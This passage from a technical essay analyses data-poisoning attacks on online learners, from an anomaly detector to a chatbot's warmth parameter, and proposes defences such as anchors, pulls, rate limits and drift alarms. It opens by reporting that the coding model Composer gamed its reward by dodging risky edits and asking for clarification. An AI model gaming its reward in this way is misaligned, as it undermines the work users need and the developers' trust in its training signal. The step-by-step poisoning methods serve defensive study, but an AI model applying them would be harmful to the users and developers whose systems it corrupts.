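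Composer still learned to exploit its reward. Besides making the invalid tool calls described earlier, it began asking users to clarify their requests instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the quality of its edits, so it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Jackson and colleagues report that the editing rate would have fallen steeply if they had not intervened. They noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward, but they don't say how long this took or how many versions they released in the meantime.

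Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes this kind of gaming easier to catch, because real users with a task to finish will object when the assistant lets them down. That is plausible for code, which often fails visibly. It is much less convincing for personal advice, because users in OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update liked the faulty model.

OpenAI took about two days after the full release to recognise its mistake, and another day or two to reverse it. In two days at full speed, Cursor could release nine or ten versions of Composer, each trained on reactions to a recent one. A fault that took as long to notice could therefore have grown over several updates. Restoring the previous version, from five hours earlier, would undo little of it, so the developer would need to keep an older version it knows is sound. Fast retraining also has an advantage, since Cursor can release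 a corrected model within hours.

Composer gets most of its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but someone who follows a chatbot's bad advice may take weeks to regret it. After the April update, OpenAI said it would change how it collects feedback to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. A developer who does this must either wait for evidence of long-term satisfaction before each update or release the update without it.

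## How far an attacker can drag a smoothed average

Exponential smoothing keeps each update small, but many small updates in the same direction can add up to a large change. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) calculated how large this change can be in a security program that monitors network traffic. The program updates its estimate of normal traffic with the same smoothing formula that a developer could use for a style parameter. They found that the size of the change depends on how quickly the average discounts old data and on the attacker's share of the new data.

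### A detector that learns what normal traffic looks like

The program is an intrusion detector. It converts each request to a web server into a list of numbers, treats the list as a point in space, and keeps a running average of these points. If a new point lies farther than a fixed distance r from the average, the detector raises an alarm and leaves the average unchanged. Otherwise it accepts the point and moves the average slightly towards it. The accepted region is a ball of radius r centred on the average, so it moves whenever the average does.

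The attacker has a harmful request that lies outside the ball. He can't edit the stored data, but he can send harmless requests that the detector accepts. Each one drags the average closer to the harmful request, and eventually the ball covers it.

Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and the current average. Security researchers generally assume that attackers know how a defence works. Knowing the average is also realistic here, because anyone who observes the same traffic can calculate nearly the same value.

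The attacker's best point lies on the edge of the ball, at distance r from the current average, in the direction of his target. The detector would reject anything farther out, and anything closer would move the average less. The ball moves with the average, so he can place his next point a little closer to the target.

### Long memory and short memory

Consider first a detector with unlimited memory, which gives equal weight to every point it has ever accepted. When it accepts its Nth point, the average moves 1/N of the way towards that point. If the detector starts with n honest points, the attacker's first point moves the average by r/(n + 1), his next by r/(n + 2), and so on. After i attack points, the total shift is

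r × [1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i)] ≤ r · ln(1 + i/n)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The inequality holds because the sum is always slightly less than the area under the curve 1/x between n and n + i, and that area is ln(1 + i/n). Solving for i shows that a shift of D radii takes at least n(e^D − 1) attack points, so the cost grows exponentially with the distance. Nelson and Joseph had found this exponential growth in 2006.

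A detector that uses exponential smoothing with a weight of 1/n behaves differently. Every accepted point moves the average by 1/n of the distance, however many points came before it. Each attack point therefore adds the same r/n, and after i of them the shift is

r · i/n

The next table compares the two for n = 1,000, assuming that no honest points arrive during the attack.

| Shift wanted | Attack points with unlimited memory | Attack points with smoothing |
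|---|---|---|
| 0.1 radii | 105 | 100 |
| 0.5 radii | 649 | 500 |
| 1 radius | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 radii | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 5 radii | about 147,000 | 5,000 |

Unlimited memory forces an attacker to use a very large number of points for a large shift, but offers almost no extra protection against a small one. It also protects a new detector less than an old one, because the number of points the attacker needs is proportional to n, the number the detector has already seen. Moving the average by half a radius takes 649 points when the detector has seen 1,000, and about 649,000 when it has seen a million.

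The drawback is that the average follows honest changes just as slowly. Network traffic varies with the time of day and with the software people use, so a detector has to keep updating what it counts as normal. Suppose honest traffic shifts permanently by half a radius. With smoothing at n = 1,000, the average covers half of that gap in about 700 points. An equal-weight average that already includes a million points needs another million. Kloft and Laskov point out that remembering everything defeats the purpose of learning continuously. Honest and poisoned points move the average in the same way, so an attacker needs fewer poisoned points to shift a detector that adapts quickly.

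Unlimited memory also makes the damage harder to undo. After an attack has moved the average by half a radius, the smoothed average recovers half of that shift after about 700 honest points, while the equal-weight average takes 1,649 because it still counts every poisoned point.

A developer can make the attack harder by choosing a larger n. With n = 10,000, a five-radius shift takes 50,000 attack points instead of 5,000, but the detector also takes ten times as long to adapt to legitimate changes.

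Kloft and Laskov also examined detectors that store a fixed number of points and discard an old one whenever a new one arrives. Discarding the oldest point or a random one lets the attacker make steady progress, so neither rule is secure. They expected better results from discarding the stored point most similar to the new one, which keeps the collection varied. But in simulations with 100 stored points, the attack still progressed at a steady rate. It was faster when the points had more dimensions, and with enough dimensions it outpaced the attack on ordinary smoothing. This is because when there are many dimensions, even the most similar stored point is usually far from the new one, so replacing it moves the average a long way.

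### What a fixed share of the data can do

So far the attacker has supplied all the new data. On a busy service, honest points arrive too, and they pull the average back. Let v be the attacker's share of the new points, and let D now be the current shift as a distance. With probability v, the next point is hostile, lies r ahead of the average and moves it forward by r/n. With probability 1 − v, the next point is honest. Honest points are centred on the starting position, so on average they lie D behind the current average and move it back by D/n. The expected change is therefore

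(1/n) × [v · r − (1 − v) · D]

While D is small, the attacker's push is stronger and the average moves towards his target. The push stays the same at every step, but the honest pull grows with D. The two balance when v · r = (1 − v) · D, which gives the limit

D = r · v/(1 − v)

An attacker with 5% of the data can expect to move the average by at most 0.053 radii. The limit is 0.11 radii with 10% of the data, 0.25 with 20%, and one radius with 50%. If his target is beyond his limit, he will probably never reach it, however long he continues.

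The smoothing weight 1/n does not appear in the limit because it scales the push and the pull equally. It does affect how soon the average gets there. After i points, honest and hostile together, the expected shift is

r · v/(1 − v) × [1 − (1 − (1 − v)/n)^i]

At v = 5%, the average covers half the distance to its limit in about 730 points when n = 1,000 and about 73,000 points when n = 100,000. The average fluctuates around its expected position, but less so when n is larger. When Kloft and Laskov simulated an attack with v = 5% and n = 100,000, the average stayed close to the predicted curve for all 500,000 steps.

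Giving the detector unlimited memory, by weighting all points equally, doesn't lower the limit either. Equal weighting still scales the push and the pull by the same factor. That factor shrinks as points accumulate, so the average approaches the limit more slowly. Starting from 1,000 points with v = 5%, the smoothed average reaches 90% of the limit after about 2,400 new points, and the equal-weight average after about 10,300.

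An attacker who supplies 5% of the data for ten years moves the average no farther than he would have within the first few thousand points.

The result is weaker against an attacker who sends all his data at once, because the formula assumes that every new point has the same chance of being hostile. Suppose n is 1,000 and 5,000 of 100,000 points (5%) are hostile. The expected shift stays below 0.053 radii if the hostile points are spread evenly, but the average moves five radii if they all arrive in one burst with no honest points among them. The hostile share therefore has to stay low over any stretch of data about as long as the detector's memory, not just over the whole year. A longer memory helps, since the same burst moves the average only 0.05 radii when n is 100,000.

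### When the detector starts rejecting honest traffic

The limit r · v/(1 − v) also depends on the assumption that the detector always accepts honest points, however far the average has moved. Kloft and Laskov call this assumption "rather artificial" and later drop it. A real detector rejects everything outside the ball, including some honest traffic if the ball has moved far enough.

Points that the detector rejects do not affect the average. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all honest points lie very close to the starting position and the attacker supplies 60% of the data. Once the average has moved more than one radius, every honest point is outside the ball and the detector rejects it. Only the attacker's points then count, so the average keeps moving for as long as the attacker sends them, instead of settling at 1.5 radii as the formula predicts.

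Real honest points are more spread out, so the detector starts to reject the ones on the far side much earlier. Each rejection raises the attacker's share of the accepted data, which moves the ball farther and causes more rejections. An attacker with well under half of the traffic might set off this runaway cycle.

Kloft and Laskov propose to stop it by watching the false alarm rate, which is the fraction of honest points that the detector rejects. If it rises above a threshold α, the operator stops the learning and restores an earlier version of the average that is known to be safe. With this protection, the expected shift is at most

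r × [v + α(1 − v)] / [(1 − v)(1 − α)]

The denominator includes the factor 1 − α because up to a fraction α of honest points are rejected, which weakens the pull. The rejected points also tend to lie on the side away from the attacker's target, so the remaining honest points are on average slightly closer to it. This adds α(1 − v) to the numerator.

At v = 5%, a threshold of 0.5% raises the limit from 0.053 to 0.058 radii, and a threshold of 2.5% raises it to 0.080. Dropping the artificial assumption therefore raises the limit only a little, as long as the operator stops the learning promptly.

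Measuring the false alarm rate is harder, because the operator of a live detector doesn't know which of the rejected points were honest. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing new traffic for perhaps 24 hours and estimating the rate before the detector learns from it. In their experiments, they measured the rate on a separate set of 500 honest requests. In a set that small, rates of 0.1% and 0.5% differ by only two false alarms, so an operator would need a much larger set.

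If the operator simply counted alarms and stopped the learning when the count rose, an attacker could halt it by sending junk that the detector is sure to reject. Counting alarms only on a test set of requests known to be honest avoids this problem, but the test set goes out of date. Genuine changes in traffic also raise the false alarm rate, so the protection may halt learning just when the detector needs to adapt.

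### The test on real web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested their formulas on 2,950 ordinary web requests recorded at a German research institute, Fraunhofer FIRST. They generated 69 attacks of 20 types with Metasploit, a toolkit for testing security. They described each request by the three-byte sequences it contained and set r so that the detector rejected about 0.1% of honest requests.

In the first experiment, the attacker controlled all new data, and the detector was the one that discards the most similar stored point. Starting from 250 stored requests, an attacker needed to send at most about 88 of his own before the detector accepted his harmful request. The average moved at roughly half the rate that the smoothing formula gives, partly because the attacker has to build real requests and can't always hit the ideal point.

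They then calculated what share of the traffic an attacker would need if honest requests kept arriving. Solving the limit for v gives

v = D/(1 + D)

where D is the required shift in radii. The 20 types of attack lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the ball, so the attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of all traffic. On a popular website that could be very expensive, but on a quiet one a single machine could supply it.

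To check the calculation, they simulated the attack that needed the largest share, which exploits a flaw in a Microsoft web server. The formula predicted that the attack would need 15.2% of the traffic. In the simulation, the attack failed at 5%, 10% and 14%, and succeeded at 16%. For this detector, the formula therefore gives a close estimate and not just a cautious upper limit, although they checked only one of the 20 types. They also found that an alarm threshold of 0.5%, five times the normal rate, was high enough that minor disturbances did not trigger the alarm.

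All the harmful requests lay very close to the ball, which helps explain why the required shares were so low. It also means unlimited memory would barely have helped the defence. With n = 1,000 and full control of the data, an attacker needs 179 attack points for the most distant type of request if the average is smoothed, and 196 if it weights all points equally.

### Fixing the zone to an anchor

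Everything so far depends on the ball moving with the average. A developer could instead centre the ball on a fixed anchor, so that the detector rejects any point farther than r from the anchor, wherever the average is.

The attacker's best point would now stay at the edge of the fixed zone, at distance r from the anchor. As the average approaches that edge, each new attack point lies closer to it and moves it less. If he controls all the data, the shift after i points is

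r × [1 − (1 − 1/n)^i]

which never exceeds r. With n = 1,000, a burst of 5,000 attack points moves the average by 0.993 radii, compared with five radii when the zone moves.

If the attacker has a share v of the points and honest points are centred on the anchor, the average settles at a distance of r · v from the anchor. The table compares this with the limit for a moving zone, still assuming that the detector always accepts honest points.

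| Attacker's share | Limit with a moving zone | Limit with a fixed zone |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 radii | 0.05 radii |
| 20% | 0.25 radii | 0.20 radii |
| 50% | 1 radius | 0.50 radii |
| 90% | 9 radii | 0.90 radii |
| 100% | none | 1 radius |

For small shares the difference is negligible. The fixed zone's main advantage is that it doesn't need the assumption. Honest points that start inside the zone stay there whatever the attacker does, so he can't make the detector ignore them, and the runaway described above can't happen.

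The advantage disappears if the developer keeps moving the anchor. Suppose he waits for the average to settle and then centres the zone on its new position, while honest users stay where they were. An attacker with a share v gains v radii in the first round, v² more in the second, v³ in the third, and so on. These gains add up to v/(1 − v) radii, the same limit as for a moving zone. If the attacker controls all the data, he gains up to a full radius each time the developer moves the anchor.

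Kloft and Laskov (2012), in the journal version of *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, make a similar argument for keeping the radius r fixed. Operators usually set it by hand after inspecting alarms, and a radius that adapted to the data would give the attacker something else to poison. They let the centre move because their detector has to follow changing traffic. If honest traffic moved outside a fixed zone, the detector would reject it until someone approved a new anchor.

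The choice therefore depends on how far honest data can move. A network's normal traffic, for example, may look completely different after a software upgrade. A setting with a small acceptable range, such as the style parameters in the next section, needs a moving zone much less.

### A guarantee against an attacker who reacts

Kloft and Laskov worked out the best attack on the simple average and calculated its effect. That is often too difficult for more complicated learning rules, especially when the attacker can watch each update before choosing his next point. Bose and colleagues therefore calculate a certificate, which is a provable upper limit on the damage an attacker can do with any strategy.

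Let θ stand for the current state of the model, which may be an average or a list of weights. Let ℓ(θ) be the damage in that state, z the attacker's next data point, and θ′ the state after the next update. At each step, there is a fixed probability that the data point comes from the attacker. He must choose it from a fixed set of allowed points. The certificate is

long-run average damage ≤ max over θ and z of [ ℓ(θ) + E λ(θ′) − λ(θ) ]

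Here E is the expected value, and λ is a function that scores each state. The developer can choose almost any λ, but a useful one gives high scores to states that are likely to lead to more damage later.

The formula works because most of the scores cancel when we add up the expression in brackets over many updates. Each new state's score is added at one update and subtracted at the next, so only the scores of the first and last states remain. Their effect on the average becomes negligible as the number of updates grows. That leaves the average damage, which can't exceed the largest value the expression can take.

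The formula takes the maximum over every state the attacker might see and every point he might send in response, so it covers an attacker who reacts to what he sees. The developer therefore doesn't have to predict his strategy.

The smoothed average with a fixed zone makes a simple example. Let θ be its shift from the anchor in the attacker's direction, and count that shift as the damage. Each update moves the average a fraction a of the way to the new point, the attacker has a share v, and honest points average zero. The expected next state is (1 − a)θ + a · v · z. If the developer chooses λ(θ) = θ/a, the expression in brackets becomes

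θ + [(1 − a)θ + a · v · z]/a − θ/a = v · z

The attacker's point can be at most r from the anchor, so the long-run average shift is at most r · v, the same limit as before. Watching the model gives the attacker no advantage over sending the most extreme allowed point every time. For a zone that moves with the average, choosing λ(θ) = θ/(a(1 − v)) gives a limit of r · v/(1 − v), again assuming honest points always count.

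Any valid choice of λ gives a true upper limit, but a poor one may give a limit so high that the certificate is useless to the developer. Bose and colleagues restrict λ to quadratic functions, which contain only squares, products and simple multiples of the numbers in θ. For the learning rules they study, a computer can then search efficiently for the λ that gives the lowest limit.

The limit applies to damage averaged over a long time, so a model could still do serious harm for a short period without exceeding it. To calculate the limit, developers need a description of the honest data, which they have to get from a sample they trust. If users' behaviour later changes, they have to recalculate the limit.

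### Adding noise to an average

A developer can also use the certificate to choose a defence. Bose and colleagues look for settings that minimise

normal error + κ × certificate

where κ sets how much the developer cares about attacks compared with everyday accuracy. The developer doesn't know in advance exactly what the honest data will look like, so they calculate this sum for several similar datasets and choose the setting with the lowest average.

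The paper's defence for averages adds random noise at each update, and the noise can be stronger in some directions than in others. In the test, the model had to estimate an average made up of 20 numbers while a reacting attacker corrupted some of the data. The researchers tuned the noise on 10 simulated datasets and tested it on 50 others. They report a much smaller error than with no defence, both when they varied the learning rate and when they varied the attacker's share of the data.

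This result is hard to explain from the update rule. The noise averages zero and doesn't depend on the data, so for any given series of poisoned points it leaves the expected position of the average unchanged and increases the expected squared error, the paper's measure of damage. Any benefit would have to come from how the simulated attacker responds to the noise. A developer should test this defence against several kinds of attacker before relying on it.

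### A pull towards zero

The other defence they tune is regularisation, which pulls a model's weights towards zero at every update. They apply it to linear classifiers, which multiply each feature of an input by a weight, add up the results and choose between two classes based on the sign of the total.

Each training example is a list of features x with a label y of +1 or −1. Write z for the label times the features, scaled so that its length is at most 1. The update is

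θ′ = (1 − ση)θ + ηz, if θ · z ≤ 1

θ′ = (1 − ση)θ, otherwise

where η is the learning rate, σ is the strength of the pull, and θ · z is positive when the classifier gets the example right. If it is already right by a comfortable margin, the example has no effect and the weights simply shrink a little.

In this case, watching the model does help the attacker. A poisoned example stops working once the classifier has learned it, so he needs to know the current weights to find one that still has an effect.

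Regularisation also limits how large the weights can become. An example can add at most η to their length, while the pull removes ση times their current length. These amounts are equal when the length is 1/σ, so weights that start below that length never exceed it. With σ = 0.01, the limit is 100, and with σ = 0.06, it is about 17. The pull towards an anchor of zero creates this hard bound only because each example has a limited effect.

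A classifier whose weights are all zero gives the same output for every input, so a strong pull toward zero also prevents the classifier from learning much from honest data. The developer can use the certificate to decide how much accuracy to give up for protection.

Bose and colleagues tested the method on three standard image collections of handwritten digits, clothing and small colour photographs. Each task was to tell two classes apart. For the digits, they chose the settings using pairs such as 4 and 9 or 3 and 8, then tested them on telling 1 from 7. An existing neural network, which stayed fixed, converted each image into features. The researchers reduced these to the 30 directions along which they varied most, and trained only a small classifier on the result.

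The attacker corrupted between 1% and 5% of the examples. The simplest attack reversed an example's label. In two stronger attacks, the attacker knew the classifier's weights at every step and used them to find the most damaging features, either in one large adjustment or in several small ones. As the theory predicts, none of these attacks did more damage than the certificate allowed. The true worst case lies somewhere between the most successful attack and the certificate. These results don't show that it is close to the certificate, though a cleverer attacker might do more damage than all three attacks did.

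### The small reward model

The experiment closest to a chatbot's feedback loop used HelpSteer, a public dataset of replies scored from 0 to 4 for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. Bose and colleagues trained a reward model on it, and they warn that an attacker could teach the model to favour a political group or an unscientific claim.

They fed each prompt and its reply into BERT, an older and much smaller language model, and again kept the 30 most variable directions of its output. The reward model then learned a weight for each direction and one constant. They trained separate reward models for helpfulness and correctness, and used the certificate to choose the learning rate and the strength of the pull. Badly chosen settings produced high certificates and left the model vulnerable to the simulated attacks, while better settings lowered the certificate.

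This covers only a small part of a real feedback loop. BERT itself did not change during training, so the attacker could influence only 31 numbers. The researchers did not train a chatbot with the resulting reward model, so the certificate limits errors in the scores but not harmful replies. Rando and Tramèr's experiment showed that faults in a poisoned reward model may or may not carry over to the chatbot.

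The certificates cover simple averages and linear models, not a full language model. The general formula holds for any learning rule, but using it requires finding the worst case over every possible state of the model. A computer can do this for a quadratic λ and a linear model. Nobody has shown how to do it for billions of interacting weights, and Bose and colleagues leave deep learning to future work. The limits based on the attacker's share may also not apply to large models, where the number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share.

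## A worked design for limiting style parameters

This example applies smoothing, a rate limit, hard bounds and an anchor to the same setting to show what each contributes. A chatbot's warmth is a single number, s, shared by all its users. s starts at its anchor, 0, and the developer updates it once a day from users' feedback. It can move by at most 0.01 a day and must stay between −0.3 and 0.3. A hostile group wants the chatbot to gush at everyone, and supplies 4.1% of the feedback that gets past the filter, the same share that a weak filter left in an earlier example. All these numbers are assumptions for illustration.

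### Training a model to obey a number

The developer has to build the warmth setting, because a language model doesn't come with one. The simplest way is to turn the number into an instruction in the system prompt, such as "be slightly warmer than usual". Another is to train the model to respond to the number itself, as Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) did at Nvidia in *SteerLM*.

The team started with a public dataset in which volunteers had scored replies for quality, humour, toxicity and other attributes. They converted the scores to whole numbers from 0 to 9 and trained one model to predict them. That model then scored the replies in other datasets, and a second model learned to write each reply from its prompt and scores. A developer who puts a humour score of 9 next to a new prompt should therefore get the kind of reply that scored 9 in training. Finally, they asked the second model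 for top-quality replies, had the first model score them, and trained the second model again on the results.

The settings controlled the model's output only loosely. At a toxicity setting of 0, its replies to 100 provocative prompts averaged 0.063 on Perspective's 0-to-1 scale. At the maximum setting of 9 they averaged only 0.104, and more than half of that rise came between settings 0 and 3. The humour setting sometimes had an abrupt effect. When a user requested a joke, the model told one at setting 9, but at 6 or below it replied that it didn't know any. The change was more gradual on the other prompt that Dong and colleagues tried.

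In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Turning up verbosity lengthened the average reply from 422 to 1,125 characters, but turning up complexity raised the reading level only from US school grade 8.5 to 9.1. One reason replies can miss the requested scores, according to *HelpSteer2* (2024), is that the original method does not explicitly make them match. A later version, SteerLM 2.0, generates several replies to each prompt and trains the model towards those that fit the request better.

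These results matter for the limits on s because the limits apply to the number, not to the chatbot's behaviour. A range of ±0.3 might allow a large change in length but a barely noticeable one in complexity. If a trait changes abruptly at some setting, a single step of 0.01 could cause the whole change despite the rate limit. The developer therefore needs to measure the replies across the whole range, for example at every 0.05 from −0.3 to 0.3, and repeat the measurements whenever the underlying model changes.

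### Adding a direction inside the network

In 2025, a team that included Anthropic researchers introduced persona vectors, which change a model's style without retraining it. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. To find the vector for a trait, the developer first has the model answer questions under two opposite instructions, one to show the trait and one to avoid it. The vector is the difference between the average activations in the two sets of answers:

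v = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

When the chatbot later writes a reply, the developer adds a multiple of the vector to the activations at one layer:

new activations = old activations + α × v

The multiplier α is the dial. In this design, it would be s times some fixed scale.

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested vectors for 53 traits on two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, using a language model to score how strongly each reply showed the trait. The vectors generally amplified exaggerated and undesirable styles much more than helpful ones. Both models already showed high empathy, and even the strongest setting raised that score by at most 10 points out of 100. Excessive validation (too much approval of whatever the user feels) was among the five traits that rose most in gpt-oss-20b.

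This suggests that turning up the warmth setting on a chatbot that is already kind might add flattery but little extra kindness. Warmth was not one of the 53 traits, so a developer would have to test this. Zeng and colleagues also did not systematically try negative multipliers, so their results provide little evidence about the range from −0.3 to 0. One of the two models tested, gpt-oss-20b, also did the scoring, which could have biased its results.

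The effect of a vector also depends on the task. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) built 36 writing-style vectors for two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Vectors for formal and informal tone were among the most reliable, while those for rhyme and screenplay style were among the weakest. Many vectors that worked on short questions weakened when the model had to write a summary or an email, although the tweet-style vector became stronger. The thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) likewise found that reliability varied across 36 sets of test questions about behaviour and personality.

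Plain instructions often work better than steering vectors. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) compared ways of changing a model's personality and found prompting the most effective. It also found that models start out so agreeable that there may be little room to make them more so. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), explicit personality cues in a prompt consistently overrode the vectors.

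Nobody can reword a prompt like "slightly warmer" to make it 0.01 stronger. A vector can be set to any strength, but its effect is less predictable. A developer could combine the two approaches by writing perhaps seven instructions of increasing warmth, testing each one, and using s to choose among them. Each switch would cause a visible jump in warmth, but only between tested versions.

*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes building style control into the model from the start. An ordinary model infers from the conversation what kind of text to write next, so whoever writes the conversation can shift that inference. Castillo and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a separate input for descriptions of the coming text. The part of the network that writes the reply can read this input but cannot change it. The model kept to its settings under hostile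 prompts that overcame prompt-based and vector-based control in comparable models.

That protects a setting within a conversation, but it would not protect s from poisoned feedback, because in that case the developer's own update changes s. If 4.1% of the votes push s to 0.3, a model like this one would follow the poisoned setting even more closely.

### Asking for a level or for a direction

How the developer collects feedback affects the attack more than any of the limits do. The developer could, for example, ask users what level of warmth they want, from −1 to 1, then average each day's answers and move s a fixed fraction of the way towards that average (exponential smoothing).

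Suppose honest users want an average of 0 and every hostile user answers 1. The day's average is then 0.041 × 1 + 0.959 × 0 = 0.041, and s moves towards that value and stops there. As in the previous section, smoothing changes how fast s drifts but not where it ends up. It gets half-way in about 7 days with a smoothing weight of 0.1 and about 69 days with a weight of 0.01.

The developer can lower the value at which s settles by limiting each answer before averaging. Since s may never exceed 0.3, the developer can count an answer of 1 as 0.3. The hostile users then contribute 0.041 × 0.3, and s settles near 0.012. However, an honest user who wants a much warmer chatbot then has no more influence than one who wants it a little warmer.

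Using the median instead of the average does not always help. If honest answers are spread evenly from −1 to 1, the hostile answers move the median to 0.043, slightly further than they move the average. If honest answers form a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the median moves to only 0.016.

The other option is to ask users which way to go. They vote "warmer", which counts as 1, or "cooler", which counts as −1, and the developer adds a tenth of the average vote to s:

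new s = s + 0.1 × average vote

This is closer to the feedback that chatbots usually collect. A user who picks the friendlier of two replies indicates which direction to move the style, but not how far.

If the honest votes cancel out, the average vote is again 0.041, but now s rises by 0.0041 every day instead of settling. This daily change is under the rate limit of 0.01, so the limit has no effect. After about 73 days, s reaches the hard bound of 0.3. Without the bound, it would pass 1 after about eight months.

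The two rules differ because stated levels pull s back once it has gone too far. An honest user who wants 0 still answers 0 when the chatbot is at 0.2, and that answer lowers s. Votes that cancel out do not lower s, however warm the chatbot has become. Multiplying the votes by 0.01 instead of 0.1 would only extend the 73 days to about two years.

Honest votes would probably stop cancelling out as the chatbot became gushing, because more people would vote "cooler". Once honest votes split about 52 to 48 in favour of cooler, they would offset the attack and s would stop rising. If honest users consistently want a level of 0, and their average vote falls one-for-one as s rises, s settles at 0.043, almost the same as with stated levels.

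But honest users can also make the drift worse. If they vote 52 to 48 for more warmth, whatever the current level, s reaches the bound in 75 days without an attacker. The GPT-4o update showed that users may approve of a chatbot that has become too agreeable, so a developer can't count on them to stop the drift.

On a small service, chance can also move s. Suppose 400 honest users vote each day and each is equally likely to choose either direction. The average vote will typically differ from zero by 0.05, which moves s by 0.005. These daily errors accumulate as a random walk, so after a year s would typically be about 0.1 from its anchor.

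### A pull towards the anchor

The developer can give direction votes the restoring force they lack by removing a small part of s every day. With a pull of 2%, the rule becomes

new s = 0.98 × s + 0.1 × average vote

The attackers still add 0.0041 a day, but the pull removes more as s grows. The two balance when 0.02 × s = 0.0041, or when s is about 0.21. s gets halfway there in 34 days. If the attackers then leave and honest votes cancel out, s falls by half every 34 days. Without the pull, it would stay where the attackers left it. The pull also limits the random wandering on the small service to about 0.025.

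The next table shows how the result depends on the attacker's share when the rate limit and hard bounds apply and honest users are neutral.

| Attacker's share | Stated levels | Direction votes | Direction votes with a 2% pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Settles at 0.01 | Reaches 0.3 in 300 days | Settles at 0.05 |
| 4.1% | Settles at 0.041 | Reaches 0.3 in about 73 days | Settles at about 0.21 |
| 10% | Settles at 0.10 | Reaches 0.3 in 30 days | Reaches 0.3 in about 45 days |
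| 20% | Settles at 0.20 | Reaches 0.3 in 30 days | Reaches 0.3 in 30 days |

A 2% pull keeps s below the bound only while the attacker's share is under 6%. A 5% pull would raise that threshold to 15% and limit s to 0.08 in the 4.1% attack.

A stronger pull also limits how far honest users can move s. Suppose they all want a level of 0.24, and their average vote equals the gap between s and 0.24. With no attackers, s would reach 0.24 if there were no pull, but only 0.20 with a pull of 2% and 0.16 with a pull of 5%. A developer who agrees that 0.24 is better can solve this by moving the anchor, but a person should make that decision after testing the new setting.

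Bose and colleagues introduce their work with a smoothed average that has a similar pull towards zero. If a developer used that rule for stated levels, with a smoothing weight of 0.1 and a pull of 2%, s would settle at 0.034 instead of 0.041 under the 4.1% attack. The pull adds little there because the honest answers already draw s back.

### What the rate limit buys

The rate limit helps against a flood of hostile votes, although it did nothing against the patient attack. Suppose hostile accounts cast 60% of one day's votes, all for "warmer", and the honest votes cancel out. The average vote is then 0.6, which would raise s by 0.06 without a limit but raises it by only 0.01 with one. If the flood continued, s would reach 0.3 in five days without the limit and in 30 days with it, giving the developer 25 more days to notice the flood and remove its votes.

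It also means that extra votes stop helping the attacker once the average vote reaches 0.1, which moves s by the full 0.01. If there is no pull and honest users stay neutral, an attacker with 10% of the votes reaches the bound as quickly as one with 60%. An attacker who knows the limit will save the surplus accounts for later.

The developer has to define the limit per day rather than per update. Cursor can update its coding assistant every five hours. If a chatbot's team moved from daily updates to that pace and kept the limit at 0.01 per update, s could rise from 0 to 0.3 in just over six days.

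The rate limit slows honest changes as much as malicious ones. If users and staff agree that the chatbot should be at 0.2, it needs at least 20 days to get there. If an embarrassing news story makes honest users vote "cooler" so heavily that the average falls to −0.6, s drops by 0.01 that day instead of 0.06. The limit therefore removes most of the influence of honest users who react strongly on a few days, but none of the influence of an attacker who pushes gently every day.

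The rate limit does the most harm during recovery. Once s has reached 0.3, the ordinary update needs at least 30 days to bring it back to 0, and every user gets the gushing chatbot in the meantime. By comparison, OpenAI took about a day to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o. A rollback, which restores an earlier approved setting, therefore has to be exempt from the rate limit.

The exemption should apply to staff and not to the automatic update. If votes could move s towards the anchor at any speed, a hostile group could undo in one day a change that honest users had built up over weeks, even though the anchor is an approved setting.

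A rollback should restore a setting that someone has tested. After a slow attack, that can't be last week's value, because the attack would already have shifted it. The developer also has to either keep updates paused or remove the hostile votes before restarting them. Otherwise the 4.1% attack will start again and run over another 73 days.

One mistake in the code could make recovery much slower. Suppose the program stores the running total of votes and applies the hard bound only when it passes the value to the chatbot. The chatbot stays at 0.3, but the stored total keeps rising and reaches about 1.5 after a year of attack. Even if every honest user then votes "cooler", the chatbot won't change until the total has fallen below 0.3, which takes 120 days at the rate limit. Control engineers call this problem windup. The developer can prevent it by applying the bound to the stored value.

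### An alarm that measures from the anchor

An alarm that compares each day's setting with the previous day's would miss the patient attack. If it goes off at a daily change of 0.005, it would not go off while s climbs to 0.3 at 0.0041 a day. A weekly comparison is not much better, because the weekly change is only 0.029 and an alarm set at 0.05 would not go off either.

An alarm that sounds when s is more than 0.1 from its anchor detects the same attack on day 25, when s is a third of the way to the bound, and detects a continuous flood on day 11. It also sounds when honest users cause the drift, as it should, because someone needs to decide whether the new style is good for people as well as popular with them.

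An attacker could stop the chatbot from learning by deliberately setting off this alarm, but this would do little harm. Unlike Kloft and Laskov's intrusion detector, a chatbot frozen at its anchor stays useful, because it keeps using a style its developer approved.

The alarm should also cover the chatbot's replies. The developer can send it the same few hundred prompts every week, have a separate model or paid reviewers score the replies for warmth, and compare the scores with those from the day the anchor was approved. This would catch a change in behaviour that the number doesn't show, for example after an update to the model's weights.

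Even with these safeguards, the developer should assume that s will eventually reach 0.3, since a patient attacker with enough votes can push it there. Before release, the team should test the chatbot at 0.3 and −0.3 as thoroughly as at 0. The bound is too wide if they wouldn't be willing to leave s at 0.3 for a month.

### Twenty settings at once

A real chatbot would have more than one style setting. With 20 of them, each between −0.3 and 0.3, an attacker could push all 20 to their limits together. The usual formula for distance gives

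0.3 × √20 = 1.34

That is almost 4.5 times the farthest any one setting can move from the anchor, even though every setting is within its own bound.

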